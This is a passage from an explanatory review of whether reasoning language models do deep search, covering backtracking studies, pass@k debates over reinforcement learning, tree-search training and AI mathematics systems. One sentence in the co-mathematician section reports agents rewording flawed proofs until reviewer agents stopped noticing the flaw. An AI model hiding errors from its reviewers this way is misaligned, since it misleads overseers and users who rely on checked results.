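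To test whether this finding was useful, the researchers generated three responses to each game and kept the one with the longest average jump. With QwQ-32B, this method solved 82% of games, compared with 76% when they chose the most common answer. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the figures were 84% and 77%. The method favors responses that explored widely, and it doesn't require knowing which responses are correct. But a solution to the Game of 24 is only three steps deep, so these experiments provide evidence about breadth and almost none about deep search.

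### Switching too early and skipping branches

Backtracking is a mistake if the abandoned branch was good. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, looked for this mistake in two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as right ones, and the models changed their approach about five times as often in the wrong answers. A model may switch often because it has no good ideas, or because it drops good ideas too soon.

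Wang and colleagues asked two other language models to judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the known answer. The judges considered at least one idea correct in more than 70% of wrong responses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a separate test the judges also approved about 18% of ideas that had led to wrong answers. If their errors were independent, a response with six incorrect ideas would have about a 70% chance of having at least one approved by mistake.

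Better evidence comes from an experiment that made switching harder. For the first 600 tokens of each new idea, the researchers reduced each model's odds of writing words such as "alternatively" by a factor of about 20. Accuracy on the 2024 competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, but only from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1's use of switching words fell by more than half. Premature switching therefore caused some failures, especially in the weaker model, but reducing it left most of DeepSeek-R1's failures in place. Telling DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to finish every idea did not help.

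Abandoning a promising idea means going back too far, which is the more damaging kind of backtracking error for the Diligent Learner. Human annotators in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) still judged an average of 73% of the reasoning in these early models' long responses to be useful, but they found that few of the models' reflections on their own work were effective.

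A model can also fail by never visiting a branch. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe models as wandering through the possibilities instead of covering them in order. In their simplest example, a solver searches a tree with two options at every choice. If q is the chance that it doesn't skip a needed branch at a given choice, d is the depth of the tree and m is the number of solutions, its chance of finding at least one is

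1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds more than 99% of the time at depth 20, 57% of the time at depth 50 and 6% of the time at depth 100. A careless searcher would therefore look almost perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions. The formula predicts sudden falls in accuracy like those on the Deep Reasoning Dataset, although overlooked links in a long list explain at least some of those falls.

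The formula assumes that the solver has time to explore everything it doesn't skip. A tree of depth 50 with two options at each choice has about 10¹⁵ endpoints, so any solver has to skip most of it. Success on hard problems therefore depends on skipping the right branches. Lu and colleagues are more persuasive about small problems, where skipping is an error. They found traces that left out required cases, went back to the wrong point or retried failed combinations. In one attempt to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens, although 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) solves it.

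### When a trace is evidence of the computation

All these studies treat the written trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. Lu and colleagues list final answers that contradict the preceding reasoning as one type of error. A trace can also contain what looks like a search but had no effect on the answer. And a network can search without writing anything, as the looped model Huginn arguably does.

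The most direct way to test whether a passage of written reasoning affects the answer is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes, but this tests only that passage. In four-in-a-row, deleting the branch for the chosen move changed 32% to 60% of moves, so the branch clearly mattered on those turns. On the other turns, the model chose the same move without the branch, relying on the remaining text or its own analysis of the board. Some passages in a trace can therefore determine the answer while others have no effect on it.

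A tree that predicts the answer is weaker evidence, because the tree and the answer may have a common cause. For example, a network may favour a square as soon as it processes the board, then write about that square first and at length, and finally choose it. The trace would then predict the move well even if writing it had no effect on the choice.

If a problem needs more successive steps than the network can carry out in one pass, and the model reliably solves new examples when it writes out its reasoning but fails when it doesn't, then some of the computation must pass through the text. This argument is strong for a long chain of links that the model has to follow one by one. It is much weaker for choosing a move in four-in-a-row, which a network might do well in one pass. Even where the argument applies, it doesn't identify which sentences the model relied on.

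Counting backtracks or measuring the depth of a trace is therefore not enough to establish whether current training produces deep search. A model might look further ahead than its trace shows, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it can also write out lookahead it doesn't use. The depth of a written tree is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on the depth of the search behind an answer.

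## Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

If the shape of a written trace can't show whether training produces deep search, researchers can instead compare which problems a model can solve at all before and after RLVR. If the trained model solves only problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts, training has made existing solutions more likely. If it also solves other problems, training has extended the model's reach.

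### What pass@k measures

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The pass@k of a benchmark is the average over its problems. A benchmark of two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| Model | p, first problem | p, second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
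|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model is more than twenty times as reliable on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts. Which model is more useful depends on how hard it is to check an answer. Checking 256 attempts at a proof with a program may take very little time. A laboratory that had to test every proposal would need about 50 tests on average to solve either problem with the base model. With the trained model, it would need one or two tests for the first problem but would never solve the second.

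Pass@k can't distinguish a small probability from zero. If a model solves a problem in 0.01% of attempts, pass@256 is 2.5%, so the problem will usually look unsolvable. Pass@k also doesn't measure how deeply a model searches within one attempt.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led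 by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

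Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The later steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, pass@256 on the same test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some ended slightly above the base model. Longer training did narrow the range of problems the model could solve, but this loss was small compared with the gain in reliability.

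The two models also tended to solve the same problems. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. As further evidence, they show that the base model assigns a fairly high average probability to the tokens of the trained model's solutions. They tested this on only two problems, and an average over a long text can hide the steps that matter. If the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the solution's perplexity, the usual measure of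 how surprising a text is to a model, by about 1.4%.

Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions scored well above its base model at every k. So SFT can extend a model's reach when its examples come from a stronger reasoner, although they may teach mathematical knowledge as well as ways of searching.

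### Answers that are right by luck

Critics object that a large k rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model was reaching correct answers by luck. They removed 12 AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems. It had one for 5 of 6 AIME problems, with one further case unclear. Programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

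One of their own printed examples shows how difficult the judgement is. All 900 residents of a town own candy hearts, and 195, 367 and 562 of them own three other things. Exactly 437 own two of the four things and 234 own three. How many own all four? If the answer is X, then

195 + 367 + 562 + 900 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 900,

which gives X = 73. The base model wrote this equation almost at once, added the numbers wrongly and got a negative answer. It noted that this was impossible and started again, failed a second time, announced a different approach, and arrived back at the same equation. This time it wrote 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it should have subtracted 905. The two errors cancelled, and it answered 73.

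Yue and colleagues present this as a correct solution. The method is right, but a strict validator would reject the solution. The example also shows that a base model can notice a contradiction and backtrack without any reinforcement learning, although here it reconsidered its approach when the error was in its arithmetic.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. A language model with eight billion parameters checks each chain of thought several times. The researchers also checked reasoning by hand and found that the base model frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. They argue that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers, because sound reasoning reaches the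 right answer more often. Their theory covers the training problems and doesn't guarantee that the benefit carries over to others. The measure also depends on the checker, which has more chances to accept a flawed solution as K, the number of attempts, grows.

### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that its Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) method showed that many more training steps could expand what a model can solve. But after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance sometimes began to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, going from 8 attempts to 32. The change raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook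 the trained one.

The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model already solves often. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on easier problems could produce progressively larger declines.

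Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts also became solvable during training. This result needs more caution, because the problems were selected for their earlier failures. A problem that the model has a 0.002 probability of solving on each attempt has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of producing at least one in the next 256 without any training. The rise in pass@256 across whole benchmarks doesn't have this weakness.

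*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that, across existing RLVR models, training removed verified successes on more problems than it added them. The two results are compatible because this one describes models people had already trained, while the other shows what a different choice of training problems can do.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the debate unresolved, cites a formal argument that no reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind can improve a base model that can't produce any correct answers. Taken literally, this limit almost never applies, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. In practice, the limit is how many attempts a laboratory can afford before the first success.

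A model can get past that practical limit without learning any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can overcome the "multiplicative barrier" of errors that compound over a long chain. If a solution takes 50 steps, the model never backtracks, and each step succeeds with probability 0.7, the whole solution succeeds about twice in 100 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the per-step probability to 0.95, the solution succeeds about 8% of the time. Every step was already likely before training, but the trained model can solve a problem that the base model had almost no chance of solving in a realistic number of attempts. Whether this is a new ability or a sharper version of an old one depends on whether ability is measured by single steps or whole solutions.

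### Combining known skills

Researchers can test this more cleanly with artificial tasks, because they decide which skills the model has before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a model can reverse a string of letters and double the last letter. Reversing "abc" and then doubling gives "cbaa", while doubling and then reversing gives "ccba". Researchers then test whether training on combinations of such operations helps the model with deeper combinations.

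*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 string operations introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2025. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final string led to substantially higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning alone across different depths of combination.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach depends on what SFT has already taught. One model first learned the separate skills, and another learned examples of the combined task. Both then had identical reinforcement learning. The model that had learned the separate skills still outperformed its version without reinforcement learning at large k, which is the sign of extended reach. For the other model, the version without reinforcement learning had caught up by k = 32, so reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more likely.

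Training a model on separate skills isn't enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared a model trained on single insertions or deletions with one trained on long mixtures of the two. The first improved little or not at all on the mixtures, and its performance stayed close to the base model's as the number of switches between skills grew. The second did better on the mixtures and about as well on single operations.

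These results, like those of Ran-Milo and colleagues, are better evidence that RLVR can teach long procedures than that it can teach search, because the task specifies which operations to apply. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far these results extend to skills that pretraining didn't supply.

### Matching the trained model without training

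If RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, sampling the base model better should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by favouring texts to which the base model gives a high probability. They aimed to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α (4 in practice) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

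Sampling from the power distribution differs from the usual method, low-temperature sampling, which applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose a first step A leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.4, while B leads to two continuations with 0.3 each. The base model chooses B 60% of the time, and low-temperature sampling with α = 4 raises that to 84%. The power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A's probability is 61%. It favours a first step with one likely continuation over a step with several less likely ones.

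Nobody can calculate this distribution over all possible texts, so a program approximates it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or the old one by a random rule that depends on how probable each is under the base model.
4. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block and the cycle repeats.

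On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method came close to RLVR on mathematics (MATH500) and science questions (GPQA), and did better on programming (HumanEval), for which the RLVR model had not trained:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 27.8% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 38.9% | 57.3% |
| RLVR | 78.5% | 39.9% | 53.7% |

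Power sampling also kept the variety of the base model's outputs, so its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above the RLVR model's for k greater than 1. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

More than three quarters of the improvement on MATH500 came from lowering the sampling temperature. Some of the method's largest leads over RLVR also reflect poor results from RLVR. RLVR barely improved another model, Phi-3.5-mini, in mathematics and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

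The method is a form of external search, since the program repeatedly returns to a randomly chosen earlier point and tries another continuation, although it has no validator. Karan and Du's result therefore suggests that base models have more ability than ordinary sampling reveals, but it doesn't show that they can use that ability without search.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test on harder problems. On 120 problems from four years of the AIME, RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME problems. With power sampling on the 2024 and 2025 problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling helped by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, though the comparison already used a fairly low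 temperature, and RLVR stayed roughly 10 points ahead.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens that account for the improvement. They ran the base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The base model generated everything else. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Using the base model's most likely token at the same positions gave 14.7%, so committing to a single token does not explain the full improvement.

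The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised pass@1 to 13.2%, a surprisingly large effect for one word. Later replacements added another 5.2 points.

Four per cent of a response of about 6,200 tokens is still about 250 tokens, and each one changes all the text after it. The experiment shows that the gain comes from a small share of choices, but not that the base model could have made those choices alone. The mixture also solved more problems than the trained model in 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), which suggests that a model can make better choices without losing variety.

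On these problems, the trained model still scored higher at 16 attempts, 40% against the base model's 30%. But its responses were twice as long, so the same number of attempts gave it about twice as much text in which to search.

### Where backtracking comes from

Models that write "wait" after reinforcement learning didn't necessarily learn to do so during that training. Zhang and colleagues cite Gandhi and others (2025), who found that base models already backtrack and check their answers, and Venhoff and others, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviours. The candy hearts solution is an example of the first finding.

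Training then makes the behaviour far more common. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the word "wait" appeared about 0.3 times per response before RLVR and 5.7 times after it. Frequency alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because inserting such words into the base model's text by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. To benefit, a model has to backtrack at the right moment and continue well afterwards.

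Researchers have also looked for changes inside the networks, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no detectable link with reasoning early in RLVR but a clear one by the end. Most of the features it tracked already existed in the base model and grew stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes what a model outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers measure different things, so both could be right.

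SFT can teach backtracking to a model that lacks it. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains models on partial solutions that contain a mistake, followed by a signal to go back one step. To go back further, the model must reject each earlier position in turn. Reinforcement learning can then improve on what SFT taught. In the puzzle experiments of *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, models that had learned from written searches then found new and highly efficient strategies during reinforcement learning.

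In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues asked whether a language model could meet a higher standard by abandoning a chain of reasoning before completing it and returning to any earlier point in its own text. They described this as an open question in public research.

### Training a model to write out a search

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, used a three-stage method to teach Llama 3 this kind of return directly. They chose Llama 3 because many open reasoning models start from base models that already show search behaviour, which makes it hard to tell what later training adds.

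First, a Llama model explores mathematics problems with Monte Carlo tree search. At each expansion, it proposes 8 next steps, completes the solution 16 times from each, and scores each step by the share of those solutions that reach the correct answer. The tree has a maximum depth of 50. With 32 cycles per problem, one tree can require about 4,000 completed solutions.

Second, a program turns the tree into a single text. It follows a branch to a wrong answer, goes back to the last step that this branch shares with a correct one, and follows the correct branch to the end. In one example, it reaches a wrong answer at node 68, returns to node 16 and finishes at node 96. A language model then rewrites the sequence in ordinary prose and adds remarks that explain the doubt and the return. The researchers used about 36,000 such solutions for SFT.

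Third, they applied RLVR to the fine-tuned model. The scores for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on one attempt per problem, were:

| Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| After SFT on searches | 69.6% | 55.0% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

RLVR produced most of the gain on two of the three tests, so these results alone don't show that the searches were necessary. A comparison with a model that learned from the same problems without searches is more useful. Kim and colleagues report that ASTRO did better than this model both after SFT and after RLVR, which supports Xiang and colleagues' proposal to combine the two methods. Using the same problems doesn't equalize compute, however, because solutions with detours are longer and building the trees takes a lot of computation.

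ASTRO's texts resemble the Diligent Learner's backtracking examples, because the tree shows which step the model should return to. But ASTRO's examples backtrack from a completed answer that an answer key identified as wrong. A model that learns from them may still struggle to recognise a failing branch partway through.

### Using trees to improve judgement

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, put tree search inside RLVR itself. They started from a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and repeated the following procedure:

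1. Select hard problems, typically those on which the model succeeds in fewer than a quarter of four attempts, which means none.
2. Build a tree by having the model propose several next steps at a time and continue to a final answer or the maximum depth.
3. Choose a path to learn from. If no answer is correct, take the wrong path on which the model was most confident.
4. Score the path +1 or −1 and pass the score back, with more weight on later steps. Once a step has led to a correct answer, later failures can't make its score negative.
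5. Compare all the unexplored ends of the tree, and continue from the one with the best combination of nearby success and depth.
6. After the search, make high-scoring steps more likely and low-scoring steps less likely.
7. Store correct solutions so that the program doesn't have to search for them again.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The procedure here scores each reasoning step separately, and the rule in step 4 of the procedure fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's definition, which counts a reasoning step as correct if some continuation from it reaches a correct solution.

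DeepSearch has the clearest comparison at equal compute. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem:

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary RLVR, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary RLVR, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

For the same compute, DeepSearch gained 1.25 points and ordinary training gained 0.08. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold improvement in efficiency over the training of the ProRL model, which took 24,000 GPU-hours to DeepSearch's 330. But DeepSearch started from the ProRL model, so it needed those 24,000 hours as well as its own 330.

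Tree search alone lowered the average score to 60.27%, and the score passed its starting point only after the researchers changed how they assigned credit to steps. Choosing the next position from the whole tree added the last 0.63 points. Judging by the paths' average scores on 1,200 very hard problems, this rule raised the share of correct paths from about 9% to about 17%. The searches went about 20 steps deep on average, compared with three in Countdown.

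ASTRO trains its model to write out a failed branch and the return from it, whereas DeepSearch trains its model on separate paths through the search tree. DeepSearch's model therefore learns which steps are worth taking, much as the apprentice in expert iteration learns from a search that it doesn't perform during play. It may still write out searches, because its starting model was a reasoning model, but training on separate paths doesn't teach it to move from one branch to another. DeepSearch's headline results measure single attempts, so they don't establish that it extends the range of problems its model can solve.

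DeepSeek's R1 report listed repeated self-improvement through tree search among the approaches that failed. ASTRO avoids the repetition by building its trees once, and DeepSearch limits the computation by searching only on hard problems. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) made wider coverage the explicit aim of tree-based training, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) pursued the same aim by ordering the training problems.

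*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that tree-based training can still give only modest gains over ordinary RLVR, and suggests this is because Monte Carlo tree search decides where to explore by counting visits to each branch. Unlike two different chess moves, two branches of text may express the same idea in different words, and the program then treats the repeated idea as unexplored. The paper replaces the separate counts with learned estimates shared across related branches, and reports better results than strong versions of ordinary tree search on mathematics with tools and on search tasks.

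## What AI research results reveal about search

Most of the training studies used problems whose answers were already known. AI systems have also produced new results in mathematics, scientific software and machine learning. To use such a result as evidence about deep search, we need to know who checked it and whether the search was external, in-context or undisclosed.

### Search programs with an automatic judge

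Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A network proposes the next line, Lean rejects it if it is invalid, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's selects which unfinished proof to extend. The mathematician Yang-Hui He recounts in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

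Lean can immediately check whether a step is legal, but not whether it helps complete the proof. AlphaProof can determine that only by searching further, so it is good evidence that external search can go deep when a reliable checker is available. It is weaker evidence that a program like AlphaProof is necessary, because in 2025 DeepMind reached 35 points, a gold-medal score, with a version of its Gemini language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

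AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. By Yang-Hui He's count, it made progress on 23 of 67 mathematical problems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) points out that a human expert has to define the automatic test in advance.

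The clearest comparison of search with simple repetition comes from Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). ERA writes programs for tasks with a numerical score, such as forecasting hospital admissions. It searches a tree in which each node is a complete program. The system chooses a program by weighing its score against the value of exploring elsewhere, and a language model rewrites that program to try to improve it.

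On 16 data-analysis competitions, ERA ranked substantially higher than the best of a thousand independent attempts by the language model, so its advantage came from building on earlier attempts, not just from making many. Aygün and colleagues attribute this advantage to tree search, which lets the system go back to another branch when one line of changes stops improving.

The researchers then applied ERA to a problem in genetics. Laboratories measure gene activity in single cells under slightly different conditions, so biologists need software that removes the differences this causes without erasing the biological ones. ERA produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best was 14% better than the best published method. ERA had optimised its programs on a separate dataset, which makes overfitting to the leaderboard less likely.

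The search was long, but it began close to good solutions. Nine of the eleven basic methods started from summaries of published work, and a tenth from a method whose code was not public. Of the 87 methods, 55 came from instructions to combine pairs of methods. Much of the best method's advantage came from combining two existing methods, which the search did on its 429th attempt.

ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the teams that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. The comparison was retrospective, and ERA used data as of May 2025, which may include corrections that the teams did not have when they made their forecasts.

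AlphaEvolve and ERA both get a score for every program they try, so most mistakes show up sooner than in a deep search. They come closest to a deep search when a line of programs improves for a while and then stalls, because the mistake may have been made many versions earlier. Aygün and colleagues explain why leaving such a line helps, but they don't say how far back the search went when returning to an earlier program was useful.

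Developers have used similar searches for less clearly defined work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research. One version extends code that people supply, while the more open-ended version starts with much less guidance and relies on tree search.

### A team of agents and a mathematician

Mathematical research rarely comes with a score. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the search among a team of agents. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with a mathematician and then starts several lines of work in parallel. Each line can use other agents to read the literature, write code or attempt a proof, and it can finish only when reviewer agents approve its report. Unlike the Diligent Learner, the system keeps its failed attempts and stores them in files that other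 agents can read.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. A finite group can be described by a list of generators and relations. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The work went as follows:

1. The system started one line of work to prove the statement and another to disprove it.
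2. An agent wrote a program that found two descriptions without the required property, and the system worked out a general way to produce more. It recognised that these did not settle the question, because the same group might have another description that works.
3. A reviewer agent noticed a method that could prove the statement, and the system switched to that.
4. Another review found a gap in the new proof, and the system marked it as incorrect.
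5. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy very clever, and saw how to fill the gap.

This is a case of abandoning one approach for another because of what the first had revealed. But the system didn't make every decision alone. An expert recognised the value of the eventual solution after the system had marked it as a failure.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the system without human help on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote as short research projects. The research organisation Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19%. Three of the 23 were problems that no previously tested system had solved.

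The improvement is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. The team of agents had up to 48 hours per problem, its own tools for searching the literature and running code, and no limit on text, whereas Epoch's usual test gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict limit on text. A comparison with many independent attempts by Gemini, like the one for ERA, would show how much the organisation of the search added.

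The reviewers can also make matters worse, because an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument sometimes revised the text until they no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare. The Diligent Learner has a similar weakness if its validator is imperfect.

### Frontier models on research mathematics

Single models soon overtook the team of agents. Yang-Hui He, who helped write the Tier 4 problems, reports scores of about zero in April 2025 and 10% that October. By summer 2026, he reports 90% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and slightly more for OpenAI's newest models. Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026, so the later scores are not strictly comparable with the 48%. But if Epoch ran these models in its usual way, a better model with Python achieved most of the gain from elaborate external search a few months later.

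Every Tier 4 answer is an exact number of about twenty digits or more, which practically rules out lucky guesses, a problem on tests with short answers. However, nobody checks the reasoning, and developers do not fully disclose how their models search.

Yang-Hui He concludes that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. His own figures for open problems suggest a much lower rate. In 2026 mathematicians contributed about fifty problems to which nobody knew the answer, and graded in advance how important a solution would be. By the autumn, the results were:

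| Grade | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

Of the 49 problems, AI alone solved five, and people working with AI solved another five. A Tier 4 problem must have a solution of manageable length because its author knows the answer, but an open problem may not. It is still remarkable that AI alone solved about ten per cent of these problems, which professional mathematicians could not solve.

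Some of the best-known results of 2026 show how little can be learned from a solution about the search behind it. In May, GPT-5.4 found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Yang-Hui He, it used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem had not usually used. The model may have tried many other fields first or thought of this one almost immediately.

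In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. A reader can easily check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. This proves the result, but the formula doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it.

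The length of a proof is also a poor guide to how much search it required. Yang-Hui He reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about fourteen million lines of Lean. Lean could check the work reliably, but mathematicians already knew the proof, so the model did not have to find out whether the overall approach would succeed.

### The 722 manuscripts

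The largest body of results, and one of the least documented, is a set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

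The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean checks that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

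Human readers must check the remaining results, and some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a favourite problem among those solved but could not understand the paper. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. Yang-Hui He says the general view is that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are simply wrong.

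OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts. Sutherland has also called on the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the 4,000 problems. The model's success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it considered minor. Without a list of the failures, readers can't tell whether the model does worse on problems that seem to need a longer search.

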